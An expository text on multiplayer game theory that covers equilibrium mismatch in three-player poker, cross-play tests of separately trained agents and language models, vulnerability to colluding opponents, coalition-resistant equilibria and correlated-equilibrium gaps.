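So far all three players have used the same equilibrium, but Szafron and colleagues also give an example in which they don't. In some equilibria of the family, player 3 bluffs half the time with the 1 and never with the 2, and in others half the time with the 2 and never with the 1.

Suppose player 2 has prepared for player 3 to bluff with the 1. After players 1 and 2 check, player 3 bets and player 1 folds, player 2 sometimes calls with the 2. If player 3 does bluff with the 1, these calls break even, because they catch enough bluffs to offset the losses when player 3 has the 4.

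But suppose player 3 uses an equilibrium strategy that bluffs only with the 2. When player 2 holds the 2, player 3 can't be bluffing and never bets with the 3, so the bet must come from the 4 and calling always loses. In the example, this situation arises in two of the 24 possible deals. Player 2 calls one time in eight and loses an extra chip each time, an average of 1/96 of a chip per hand. This lowers player 2's average from −1/48 to −1/32, although all three players are using strategies from the equilibrium family. The combined profile isn't an equilibrium, since player 2 could win back the 1/96 by not calling with the 2.

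Szafron and colleagues mention only player 2's incentive to switch, but player 1 has a larger one. In every equilibrium of the family, player 1 starts by checking because the others would call a bluff often enough to make it unprofitable. Some of those calls must be made with the 3. The probability that player 2 calls with it and the probability that player 3 does so after player 2 folds must add up to at least 1/2, but it doesn't matter how they divide it. In the mixed profile, player 2 never calls with the 3 and player 3 does so a quarter of the time, so the total is only 1/4, because each strategy relies on the other player calling more often.

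Player 1 can take advantage of this by betting with the 1. There are six deals in which player 1 holds that card:

- In four of them an opponent has the 4 and calls, so player 1 loses 2 chips.
- In one, player 2 has the 3 and player 3 has the 2. Both fold, and player 1 wins 2.
- In one, player 2 has the 2 and folds, and player 3 has the 3 and calls a quarter of the time. Player 1 wins 1 on average.

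The total is −5 chips over the six deals, 1 chip better than checking and then folding to any bet, which loses 1 chip in each. Betting with the 2 improves the total by the same amount, so player 1 can gain 2/24, or 1/12 of a chip per hand. Player 3 has nothing to gain. NashConv is therefore 1/12 + 1/96 = 3/32, nine times player 2's incentive.

Some strategies in the family are safer than others. Player 2 should bluff equally often with the 1 and the 2, since in those equilibria it never makes the risky call with the 2. Player 3 should never bluff with the 1. Szafron and colleagues prove that player 2 then averages at least −1/48 and player 3 at least 1/24, whichever strategies from the family the others use. Player 1 has only one strategy in the family, and its average can fall to −1/32.

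This protection is limited because it assumes that everyone else plays a strategy from the family, which means player 1 never opens with a bet. It also doesn't cover two players working together against the third.

Billingham gives a reason to think that sensible players might end up in different equilibria. In a further simplified game with three equilibria, players 1 and 2 both want player 3 deterred from bluffing, but each does best in an equilibrium where the other makes the extra calls. If each plays their part in the equilibrium they prefer, neither makes those calls. With a pot of ten chips, a bluff by player 3 then wins ten chips one time in six and loses one chip the other five times, so player 3 should always bluff with the lowest card. Billingham concludes that rational players are unlikely to settle at an equilibrium in this game when the pot is larger than seven chips.

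### Agents trained separately

The same problem arises when learning programs are paired with partners from another training run. In the 2017 paper that introduced NashConv, Lanctot and colleagues also proposed a test for this, called joint-policy correlation. They trained pairs of agents several times, changing only the random seed, then paired every first player with every second player. They recorded the total rewards in a table, with pairs that trained together on the diagonal and pairs from separate runs elsewhere. The measure is how far the average reward off the diagonal falls below the average on it, as a proportion of the diagonal average.

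In laser tag, two agents each see only part of a maze, and one scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam. On one small map, pairs that trained together scored a total of 30.44 points per episode, and pairs from separate runs scored 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On a larger map, where the agents saw less of their surroundings, the total fell from 20.15 to 5.71, a loss of 71.7%. Two other games, in which agents collected apples or walked to a destination, showed almost no loss. Lanctot and colleagues presume that these games require no coordination.

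These agents may not have been in equilibrium, and the test doesn't measure what either could gain by switching strategies. But it shows how much an agent's results in training can overstate its results with agents it hasn't trained with. Training against a mixture of earlier agents, instead of a single partner, cut the two losses to 5.5% and 15.0%.

Researchers now usually call this kind of test cross-play. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) lists it as the standard measure for cooperative games, alongside exploitability and NashConv for competitive ones. Cooperative games need cross-play because two incompatible conventions can each earn the highest possible score and so each have a NashConv of zero.

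Ordinary self-play still does badly on such tests. In Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, self-play agents scored between 145 and 195 on six kitchen layouts with their training partners, but between −81 and 40 with partners from other runs. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) compare these earlier results with scores from language models that write a strategy as a computer program, test it with copies of itself and revise it. They told the models to write programs that would work with unfamiliar partners. Programs from separate runs of Claude Fable 5.1 scored between 130 and 218 when paired with each other, and between 134 and 231 with their own copies.

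The separate runs used the same model, so they may have agreed because of what it learned before the experiment. Chirra and colleagues checked for this and found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six layouts, yet its programs also beat all the earlier methods in the comparison. Programs by different models also worked together fairly well, including on two newly designed layouts. However, when models were instructed only to score highly in self-play, the more capable models' programs scored higher with copies of themselves, but their scores dropped more with programs from other runs.

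Language models that choose each move directly have had more trouble. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or off to tell Bob which it is. They gain 10 if Bob guesses correctly and lose 10 if he guesses wrong. Alice can also give up 5 to let Bob see the animal, which guarantees a net reward of 5. "Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" are both perfect conventions, but a player cannot know which one a stranger will use.

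In one game, Gemini 3 Pro as Alice decided that a light naturally meant a cat, while GPT-5.2 as Bob decided that it naturally meant a dog. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, did better. As Alice, they paid for Bob to see the animal, and as Bob, they declined to guess from the light. This strategy is also an equilibrium. Its payoff is half that of a shared convention, but it doesn't require the players to have agreed on one. When Hayler and colleagues gave all the models the same written principles for coordinating, the models consistently chose this safe option.

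People often solve such problems by choosing whatever stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 language models questions that human volunteers in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered. When asked to coordinate, the models in the main comparison did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones. Models from the same family agreed more often than mixed groups, and extra reasoning didn't help.

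### When separate strategies do fit together

Some multiplayer games do have interchangeable equilibria. A constant-sum polymatrix game splits into a two-player game for each pair of players. If every equilibrium of the whole game is also an equilibrium of each two-player game, the two-player argument applies to each pair separately, so players can use strategies from different equilibria without loss. MacQueen and Wright prove that if a game comes close to meeting these conditions, the possible loss is correspondingly small.

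Poker doesn't split up exactly like this, but it may come close when the players are competent. MacQueen and Wright used a faster variant of CFR to train 900 strategy profiles for three-player Leduc poker, in 30 batches of 30, then played strategies from different profiles against each other within each batch. In a typical batch, the most that any player lost by facing strategies from other profiles was roughly a hundredth of a chip per hand. But all the profiles came from one algorithm, and the random differences between their starting points were tiny. A toy version of the cooperative card game Hanabi was much further from meeting the conditions, and strategies learned in self-play did badly with new partners.

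Agents from separate training runs can also work well together in more complicated settings. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that driving agents from five independent runs succeeded about as often with one another as with their own copies. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) varied the code as well as the random seed. They trained agents for the cooperative card game Yokai with Other-Play, a method that discourages arbitrary conventions. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners trained by the same code and 4.85 with partners trained by different code. This result covers only one method in one game, but the agents evidently didn't need identical training code to play well together.

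An equilibrium strategy can also do well against opponents who don't play equilibrium strategies. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018) entered one of the safer Kuhn poker strategies against ten agents from a class project in *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game*. It finished first, with about 281,000 chips to the runner-up's 254,000. But one of the students' agents lost more than 950,000 chips, so a good part of the winnings may have come from very weak play.

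Agents that play well with agents from separate training runs may still play poorly with anyone else. In the full game of Hanabi, where the top score is 25, Chirra and colleagues tested agents trained by a self-play method that keeps more randomness in their strategies. The agents averaged 24.48 with their own copies and 24.43 with agents from other runs, but 11.64 with bots trained on human games and 4.41 with a bot that follows a convention popular among human players. Claude Fable 5.1's programs played worse with one another, but given a written description of that convention, they averaged 20.25 with the same bot.

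## How much can the other players cost an agent, separately or together?

An agent with an equilibrium strategy can still lose heavily if the other players behave differently from its training partners. NashConv does not bound that loss, because outside two-player zero-sum games an opponent's gain from switching strategies need not equal the agent's loss.

Consider a farmer and a neighbour. The farmer chooses whether to plant a field, and the neighbour chooses whether to close the gate to a pasture. If the gate is open, cattle eat the crop. The farmer's payoff comes first in each cell:

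| | Gate closed | Gate open |
|---|---|---|
| **Plant** | 10, 0 | −2, 0 |
| **Leave bare** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the farmer plants and the neighbour closes the gate. The farmer has the highest payoff in the game, and the neighbour receives 0 whatever happens. Neither can gain by switching, so NashConv is 0. But the neighbour could reduce the farmer's payoff by 12 by leaving the gate open. An opponent's gain can also be harmless. If the neighbour could gain 5 by painting the closed gate, NashConv would be 5, although the farmer would lose nothing.

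### Vulnerability and the guaranteed payoff

MacQueen and Wright use the term vulnerability for the most that a player's payoff can fall when the others change their strategies and the player does not. For player i in the profile σ, it is

Vulᵢ(σ, S) = uᵢ(σ) − min over σ′₋ᵢ in S of uᵢ(σᵢ, σ′₋ᵢ),

where S is the set of strategies the other players might use. If S contains every possible strategy, this is the worst case. A smaller S represents an assumption about the opponents, for example that they all learned by self-play.

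The guaranteed payoff is the most a player can be sure of whatever the others do:

max over τ of [ min over σ₋ᵢ of uᵢ(τ, σ₋ᵢ) ].

When the farmer plants and the gate is closed, the farmer's vulnerability is 10 − (−2) = 12. The guaranteed payoff is 0, which the farmer gets by leaving the field bare.

A low vulnerability isn't necessarily good. A farmer who leaves the field bare has a vulnerability of 0, and so does one who plants while the gate is open, because the other players can't lower either farmer's payoff. Vulnerability is measured from the payoff in the current profile and exploitability from the value of the game, so the two can differ even in two-player zero-sum games. In Kandasamy's game, when player 1 always plays B and player 2 always plays C, player 1 receives 5 but could receive as little as 1. Player 1's vulnerability is therefore 4, while the exploitability of always playing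 B is 2/3. At an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, both are zero.

### Two opponents against one

In the odd-one-out game, where a player who differs from the other two pays 1 to each of them, NashConv is 0 both when everyone plays H and when everyone tosses a coin to choose between H and T. Player 1's average payoff is also 0 in both cases, but the amount Player 1 could lose if the other two changed their strategies is different.

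At (H, H, H), if the other two players both switch to T, player 1 becomes the odd one out and receives −2, so player 1's vulnerability is 2. If player 1 tosses a coin instead, two opponents who choose the same action make player 1 the odd one out only half the time. Player 1's average payoff then falls to −1, so the vulnerability is 1.

One opponent could not do this alone. At (H, H, H), a single opponent who switches becomes the odd one out and pays player 1. When everyone tosses a coin, player 1's average stays at 0 if a single opponent switches.

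No strategy is safer than the coin. If player 1 plays H with probability p, player 1 loses 2p on average when both opponents play T and 2(1 − p) when both play H. At least one of these losses is 1 or more, so the best payoff player 1 can guarantee is −1. The same is true for the other two players, so the three guaranteed payoffs add up to −3, although the actual payoffs always add up to 0. In a two-player zero-sum game, the guaranteed payoffs are v and −v, which do add up to 0. The sum is lower with three players because each player's guarantee has to allow for the other two combining against them, which cannot happen to all three at once.

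If player 1's strategy is fixed, the opponents can minimize player 1's payoff without a shared source of randomness. Player 1's expected payoff against any mixture of their actions is a weighted average of the payoffs against fixed pairs of actions, so it can't be lower than the lowest of those payoffs. Some fixed pair, such as (H, H), therefore lowers player 1's payoff at least as much as any mixture.

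### Games made up of two-player games

Coordination between opponents matters less in a constant-sum polymatrix game, which is made up of a two-player constant-sum game between each pair of players. But MacQueen and Wright use a three-player example, Offense-Defense, to show that an equilibrium of such a game can still leave a player vulnerable to losses if the others change strategy.

Player 0 can relax or defend. Players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or each other. An attack on player 0 wins β from player 0 if player 0 relaxes, and nothing if player 0 defends. If player 1 attacks player 2 while player 2 attacks player 0, player 1 wins β from player 2, and the same holds with players 1 and 2 swapped. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, neither wins anything.

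Suppose player 0 relaxes while the other two attack each other. Everyone receives 0. If player 1 attacked player 0 instead, player 1 would win β from player 0 but lose β to player 2, so switching would gain nothing. Player 2 is in the same position, and player 0 would gain nothing by defending. The profile is therefore an equilibrium, but if players 1 and 2 both attack player 0 instead, they win β each and player 0 loses 2β. Defending would have prevented this loss without lowering player 0's equilibrium payoff.

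The equilibrium is fragile because players 1 and 2 are held back only by each other. Player 1 would gain β by attacking in its two-player game with player 0. MacQueen and Wright call a profile γ-subgame stable if no player could gain more than γ in any one of the two-player games, so the profile above is only β-subgame stable.

Most games don't split up exactly. Let δ be the largest difference between any player's payoff in the real game and in some constant-sum polymatrix game that approximates it. If the profile is γ-subgame stable in the approximation, then with n players

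vulnerability ≤ (n − 1)γ + 2δ.

The proof has three steps:

1. Vulnerability is the difference between two payoffs. Each is within δ of its counterpart in the polymatrix game, so replacing both changes the difference by at most 2δ.
2. In the polymatrix game, each opponent affects only its own two-player game with the agent. The worst total is therefore the sum of the worst results in the separate games, and the opponents gain nothing by planning together.
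3. Each two-player game is constant-sum, so the agent loses exactly what the opponent gains. Subgame stability limits that gain to γ, and there are n − 1 opponents.

In Offense-Defense, δ is 0, γ is β and n is 3, so the bound is 2β, exactly what player 0 can lose.

A programmer who uses self-play doesn't know in advance which profile it will produce. MacQueen and Wright therefore prove that when the players learn by minimizing regret, their strategies form an approximate equilibrium of the polymatrix game, even if each strategy is later used separately. If every such approximate equilibrium is γ-subgame stable, the bound holds whichever one the players learn.

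The bound is useless for games that don't resemble a polymatrix game. In the odd-one-out game, a player's result depends on whether the other two agree, which no sum of two-player games can capture. The closest constant-sum polymatrix game pays everyone −1/2 whatever they do. Its payoffs differ from the real ones by as much as 3/2, so the bound is 3, the full distance between the best and worst payoffs.

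### The test in Leduc poker

MacQueen and Wright tested the bound on the strategies they had trained for three-player Leduc poker, a small game with eight cards and two rounds of betting. For each of 30 batches of strategy profiles, they used gradient descent to fit a polymatrix game. They penalized the fit for errors in the payoffs and for any gain a player could make within a single two-player game.

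On average, δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004. With three players the bound is 2γ + 2δ, or about 0.026 chips per hand. The bounds were on average 2.51 times the vulnerability that MacQueen and Wright measured in matches within each batch, with a range of 1.89 to 3.05 times.

They repeated the test with their toy version of Hanabi. One player sees which of two hands has been dealt and sends one of two signals to the other two players, who must both identify the hand. Everyone receives 1 if both do and 0 otherwise. Players from different training runs learned opposite meanings for the signals, so a player could lose almost 1 when matched with partners from another run. The fitted polymatrix game gave a payoff of 0.5 in every case, with δ = 0.5 and γ close to 0. The resulting bound of about 1 was correct but uninformative, since no player can lose more than 1 in this game.

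The Leduc figures for fit and vulnerability apply only to opponents trained in the same way, because MacQueen and Wright fitted the polymatrix game to payoffs from play among strategies in the same batch. These strategies were also fairly similar. The two most different profiles in a batch were typically 0.22 apart, on a scale from 0 (identical play) to 1 (no overlap in how hands end). The batch with the most varied strategies also had the highest vulnerability.

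The bound is mainly useful for explaining why these strategies can replace one another with little loss. In the part of the game they reach, Leduc poker is almost a sum of two-player games. The researchers could not use the bound to avoid measuring vulnerability, because they had to play out the match-ups to fit the game.

### Opponents who plan together

To minimize the agent's payoff, opponents need shared randomness if they must choose their strategies first and the agent can respond, but not if they already know the agent's strategy. Suppose players 2 and 3 in the odd-one-out game form a team against player 1. If they randomize separately, they will sometimes disagree, which puts player 1 in the majority and earns player 1 a chip. Whatever probabilities they choose, player 1 has a reply that averages at least 0. If they instead toss one coin in secret and both follow it, they never disagree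 and player 1 can't predict them. Player 1 then averages −1 with any strategy, so the shared coin gains the team one chip per round.

In a team-maxmin equilibrium, which von Stengel and Koller introduced in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (1997), the team members randomize separately and choose the strategies that guarantee their team the highest payoff. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) explains that this idea is appealing because the team's value is unique and no other equilibrium is better for the team.

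A team that can coordinate may do better. *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) distinguishes three cases: the members have no way to coordinate, they agree on plans before play, or they communicate privately during play. To coordinate before play, they can write several joint plans, put them in envelopes and draw one at random. They don't need to meet beforehand if they can all use a public signal, such as a clock, to pick the same envelope.

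Farina illustrates the difference with a game in which two team members and an opponent each turn a penny to heads or tails. The team wins 1 if all three match. If the members randomize separately, they can guarantee only 1/4. With a shared coin, they always match each other and match the opponent half the time, so they guarantee 1/2. The opponent can also hold the team to 1/2 by tossing a coin. The team's guarantee equals this limit when the members share a coin, as in the minimax theorem, but is only half of it when they randomize separately.

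The worst opponents for an agent are a team that communicates privately throughout play, and they are also the easiest to compute. Such a team is in effect a single player, so the game becomes a two-player zero-sum game and ordinary methods apply. If the team can't coordinate at all, its payoff depends on products of its members' probabilities. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) notes that even two teammates may then need probabilities that are irrational numbers. A team that coordinates only before play falls between these cases. It can be treated as one player with an imperfect memory, who at one decision doesn't know what it knew at another. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) uses this correspondence to define the team's solution as an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

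### What colluders can win at poker

Coordination before play is the natural model for cheating at poker, since colluders can agree on tactics beforehand but can't openly discuss their cards at the table. *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2020) computes what two colluders can win from a third player who knows their plans but not which plan they have drawn. For Kuhn poker with 12 cards, an algorithm from 2018 took nearly five hours to get within 50% of the best result, while the new one found the best result exactly in 17 seconds.

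What the pair can guarantee is also the most they can be sure of taking from the third player, so with the sign reversed it is the third player's guaranteed payoff. For three-player Kuhn poker with four cards, this can be compared with the payoffs in the family of equilibria that Szafron and colleagues found. All figures are in chips per hand:

| Player without a partner | Payoff in the equilibrium family | Guaranteed payoff |
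|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | −0.031 to −0.021 | −0.038 |
| Player 2 | −0.021 | −0.027 |
| Player 3 | 0.042 to 0.052 | 0.042 |

Player 3, who acts last, can secure 1/24 of a chip per hand even against colluders, which equals player 3's payoff in the least favourable equilibrium of the family. Players 2 and 3, however, can hold player 1 to −0.031 chips per hand while randomizing independently, by using the equilibrium in which player 2 bluffs most. Coordinating their random choices lowers player 1's payoff by a further 0.007.

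A simple scheme is enough for the colluders. Farina and colleagues also limited the number of plans the pair could draw from and let only one partner randomize within each plan. Against player 1, the pair won 0.0208 chips per hand with one plan and 0.0379, the best possible result, with two.

If players rotate seats, a player averages 0 when everyone uses the same equilibrium. Averaging the colluders' winnings over the seats therefore gives the gain from collusion. In four-card Kuhn poker, it comes to only 0.008 chips per hand. In Leduc poker it is much larger:

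| Leduc variant | Colluders' average winnings, chips per hand |
|---|---|
| 4 ranks, 1 raise | 0.12 |
| 3 ranks, 1 raise | 0.30 |
| 2 ranks, 2 raises | 0.88 |

None of these is exactly the version MacQueen and Wright tested, but even the smallest figure is more than ten times the vulnerability of about 0.01 that they measured. The colluders can win these amounts from any strategy, however well trained, so a measurement against similarly trained opponents can badly understate the worst case.

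How much colluders can win seems to depend on whether they can raise. *Team Correlated Equilibria in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games via Tree Decompositions* (2021) reports that in a four-player Leduc game, three players colluding against the last player win a combined 0.347 chips per hand, but lose 0.146 if they aren't allowed to raise.

These calculations assume that the colluders share their winnings and play perfectly. Poker rules forbid such arrangements, but *Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017) points out that players can also collude implicitly, by signalling through legal play without sharing any money.

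### Equilibria that withstand coalitions

One response is to use a stricter definition of equilibrium. In a strong Nash equilibrium, which Robert Aumann proposed in 1959, no group of players can switch strategies together in a way that benefits every member. A Nash equilibrium rules this out only for individual players.

Many games have no strong equilibrium. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) use the prisoner's dilemma as an example in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*. Two players each receive 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 1 and the other receives 0. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. But both would gain by switching to cooperation together, so this equilibrium isn't strong.

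The odd-one-out game has no strong equilibrium either. Its only Nash equilibria are all heads, all tails and everyone tossing a coin. At all heads or all tails, any pair can gain 1 each by switching together. When everyone tosses a coin, any pair can gain 1/2 each by agreeing to play the same action.

Rejecting mutual defection because of an agreement to cooperate that neither prisoner would keep may seem unfair. In 1987, Bernheim and colleagues proposed the coalition-proof equilibrium, which considers only self-enforcing agreements, those that no smaller group within the coalition would have reason to break. *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) describes it as suitable for players who can talk but can't make binding commitments. Mutual defection passes this weaker test because the agreement to cooperate isn't self-enforcing.

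But none of the odd-one-out game's three equilibria is coalition-proof either. If players 2 and 3 agree to play T while player 1 keeps playing H, each of them earns 1, the most either can get, so neither has a reason to break the agreement. An agreement between two players is also self-enforcing when the third is tossing a coin.

Liu and colleagues look for the joint strategy that gives coalitions the least to gain from deviating. For every coalition, they find the joint deviation that would raise its members' total payoff the most, and divide that gain by the number of members. The coalition exploitability is the largest of these averages. If only single players may deviate, it is the best-response gap.

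In the odd-one-out game, coalition exploitability is 1 at (H, H, H) and 1/2 when everyone tosses a coin, so it distinguishes two equilibria that both have a NashConv of 0. It can't go lower than 1/2 in this game. Any pair can secure a total of at least 1 by agreeing on whichever action the third player uses less often. The three pairs' current payoffs add up to 0, because each player belongs to two pairs and the game is zero-sum. The pairs' possible gains therefore add up to at least 3, so at least one pair can gain at least 1, or 1/2 per member. A NashConv of 0 is always attainable, but the lowest possible coalition exploitability has to be worked out for each game.

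Checking every coalition takes a lot of computation because n players can form 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with a coalition's size. Limiting coalitions to two or three members makes a given joint strategy easier to check, but does not necessarily make the best one easier to find. Liu and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal joint strategy is NP-hard even if only single players may deviate. Their algorithm is efficient when each player's payoff depends on few others and these dependencies form a nearly tree-like network. In poker, everyone's actions can affect everyone's payoff, so the algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of players.

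Strong equilibria, like Nash equilibria, are easier to check than to find. *On the Verification and Computation of Strong Nash Equilibrium* (Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm, 2017) shows that checking whether a profile is a strong equilibrium takes polynomial time. Finding one is NP-complete even when the number of players is fixed. *On the complexity of strong Nash equilibrium* (Gatti and Rocco, 2013) proves that a strong equilibrium in which players randomize can exist only if the payoffs satisfy a special linear relation. In two-player games, the payoffs from the actions in use must all lie on a straight line when plotted. Most games don't meet this condition. Constant-sum games do, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that such an equilibrium exists, as the odd-one-out game shows.

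### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

One objection to vulnerability and the guaranteed payoff is that they allow for opponents who ignore their own interests. The farmer can guarantee 0 by leaving the field bare, but this means giving up 10 to guard against a malicious neighbour. Similarly, a driver's worst case is that other drivers crash into the car on purpose, and guarding against that would mean staying at home.

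The objection is strongest when harming the agent would also lower the opponents' own payoffs. It is weaker in the odd-one-out game, where two players who turn on the third gain 1 each, and in poker, where colluders keep what they win. Over repeated play, even harm that brings no immediate gain may be useful, because a player who can inflict it has a threat to use against the others. In Billingham's simplified Kuhn poker with a pot of five chips, if player 3 bluffs with the lowest card more than a fifth of the time, player 1 can reduce player 3's profit without reducing its own. Player 1 can also target player 2, but loses some profit by doing so.

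A measure could count only the harm from switches that benefit the players who make them. This would reduce the farmer's vulnerability from 12 to 0, because the neighbour doesn't gain by opening the gate. But if the neighbour preferred an open gate by even a thousandth of a point, it would be 12 again. Such a measure therefore depends on knowing the opponents' payoffs exactly, whereas the worst-case measure doesn't require knowing them.

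A better approach may be to rule out only behaviour that makes no sense. MacQueen and Wright illustrate this with a game called Bad Card, in which three players put money in a pot and a dealer gives one of them a bad card and the others good cards. The player with the bad card can fold, which returns everyone's money, or stay in. Staying in wins only if both of the others fold, and they have no reason to. The game becomes exactly a polymatrix game if players with good cards aren't allowed to fold. A vulnerability bound may therefore be much tighter for sensible opponents than for all opponents, but it then doesn't cover opponents who make mistakes.

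A more modest goal is an equal share, which in a symmetric game with a fixed total payoff means averaging at least the total divided by the number of players. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Securing Equal Share* that even this can be impossible against opponents who use fixed strategies and don't collude. For example, the payments in the odd-one-out game can be reversed so that the odd one out collects 1 from each of the others. If player 2 always plays H and player 3 always plays T, player 1 always matches one of them and loses 1 every round.

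Players 2 and 3 can bring about this worst case just by pursuing their own interests. If player 1 tosses a coin, players 2 and 3 each earn an average of 1/2 and would do worse by switching, so all three are in equilibrium. Player 1 still receives −1, the guaranteed payoff in this game.

Ge and colleagues find that an agent can secure an equal share if its opponents all use the same strategy and change it slowly enough for the agent to learn it. If the strategy is fixed, the agent can get an equal share by copying it, because players who all use the same strategy in a symmetric game receive the same average payoff. An agent trained only by self-play can't do this in the original odd-one-out game, because it has no way to learn whether its opponents have settled on heads or tails.

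## What do correlated-equilibrium gaps measure?

NashConv assumes that the players randomize independently. If they share a signal, such as a traffic light or a coin flip, their joint play can be stable without being a Nash equilibrium. The correlated equilibrium (CE) and coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) gaps measure how far joint play is from this kind of stability.

### The traffic-lights game

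Two drivers reach a crossing at the same moment, and each can go or wait. If both go, they crash and lose 10 each. If only one goes, that driver gains 1. All other payoffs are 0:

| | Go | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Go** | −10, −10 | 1, 0 |
| **Wait** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver always goes and the other always waits, which is efficient but unfair. In the third, each driver goes with probability 1/11. A driver who goes then earns 1 ten times in eleven and loses 10 once, which averages 0, the same as waiting. Both drivers wait in 100 of every 121 meetings and crash in one. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller and colleagues, 2021) calls this equilibrium "clearly unsatisfactory".

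The drivers do better with a traffic light that uses a coin toss to decide which of them sees green, while the other sees red. A driver who sees green expects the other to wait, so going earns 1 and waiting earns 0. A driver who sees red expects the other to go, so waiting earns 0 and going loses 10. Neither driver gains by disobeying the light, and each earns 0.5 on average.

Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium (CE) in 1974. A device draws a joint action from a distribution that everyone knows, and privately recommends to each player their own action in it. The distribution is a CE if no player gains by disobeying a recommendation while the others obey theirs.

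### Deviating before or after the recommendation

In a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), players have fewer ways to deviate. They must decide before seeing a recommendation whether to follow it, and a player who opts out must commit to one fixed action. Write σ(a) for the probability of the joint action a, aᵢ for player i's part of it and a₋ᵢ for the rest. Marris and colleagues define the two gaps as

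CE gap = sum over players i and recommendations aᵢ of [ max over a′ of Σ σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × ( uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ) ]₊

CCE gap = sum over players i of [ max over a′ of Σ σ(a) × ( uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a) ) ]₊

In the CE gap, the sum is over the other players' actions a₋ᵢ, and the player can choose a different replacement a′ for each recommendation. In the CCE gap, the sum is over all joint actions a, and one a′ replaces every recommendation. The positive part [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

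A driver at the crossing who commits to going earns 1 in half of cases and crashes in the other half, for an average of −4.5. That is 5 less than obeying the light. Committing to waiting earns 0, which is 0.5 less than obeying. The best deviation therefore has a gain of −0.5, whose positive part is 0.

NashConv didn't need this correction, because a player could always keep the current strategy and gain 0. Following the light isn't a fixed action, so every fixed action can be worse than obeying. Without the positive part, one player's loss could hide another player's gain. Suppose a faulty light shows green to driver 1 alone in 40% of meetings, to driver 2 alone in 5%, and to neither in 55%. Driver 1 averages 0.4 by obeying and 0.45 by always going. Driver 2 averages 0.05 by obeying and at most 0 with a fixed action. The two differences, 0.05 and −0.05, add up to 0, although driver 1 would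 rather ignore the light. The positive part keeps the CCE gap at 0.05. (It makes no difference to the CE gap, because a player can always "replace" a recommended action with itself.)

A player who can replace each recommendation separately can also replace them all with the same action, so the CE gap is never smaller than the CCE gap, and every CE is a CCE. If the players randomize independently, a recommendation carries no information about what the others will do, so seeing it before deviating gives a player no advantage, and both gaps equal NashConv. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore a CE.

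With two actions per player, CE and CCE are the same. A driver who commits to going changes only the meetings in which that driver would have seen red. With three actions they can differ. Gibson (2013), in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, gives an example in which the column player always receives 0 and the row player receives:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 2 |
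| **C** | −1 | 1 |

The device recommends (A, a) half the time, and (B, b) and (C, b) a quarter of the time each. The row player averages 1.25 by obeying, while the best fixed action, B, earns 1, so the CCE gap is 0. But a row player who sees the recommendation C knows that the column player will choose b, and can gain 1 by switching to B. This happens a quarter of the time, so the CE gap is 0.25.

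### Approximate and multi-move versions

Researchers agree on what an exact CE is but not on how to measure an approximate one. Marris and colleagues describe two definitions. The first limits how much a player can gain by disobeying a recommendation after receiving it. The second limits that gain multiplied by the recommendation's probability, and is easier to compute. *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2022) uses a third, which adds up these weighted gains over all of a player's recommendations.

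Suppose a player could gain 5 by disobeying any of ten recommendations, each of which arrives with probability 1/100. The distribution then has an error of 5 by the first definition, 0.05 by the second and 0.5 by the third. The CE gap is the sum of the third figure across all players.

In games with several moves, the device can recommend a complete plan before play begins or reveal each recommended move only when the player reaches the relevant decision. An extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE) uses move-by-move recommendations. In the coarse version (EFCCE), players decide at each point, before seeing the next recommendation, whether to follow it. If CE and CCE refer to complete plans, every CE is an EFCE, every EFCE is an EFCCE and every EFCCE is a CCE, so the best total payoff can only stay the same or rise along this list. Marris and colleagues use complete plans, partly because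 the device then needs to communicate only once.

### Regret and the two gaps

These gaps are useful in machine learning because they equal the players' regret. Suppose the players have played T rounds, and let σ(a) now be the share of rounds in which they chose the joint action a. Player i's average regret for not having always played a′ is

(1/T) × sum over rounds t of [ uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ(t)) − uᵢ(a(t)) ].

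Rounds with the same joint action contribute the same amount. Grouping them gives

Σ σ(a) × ( uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a) ),

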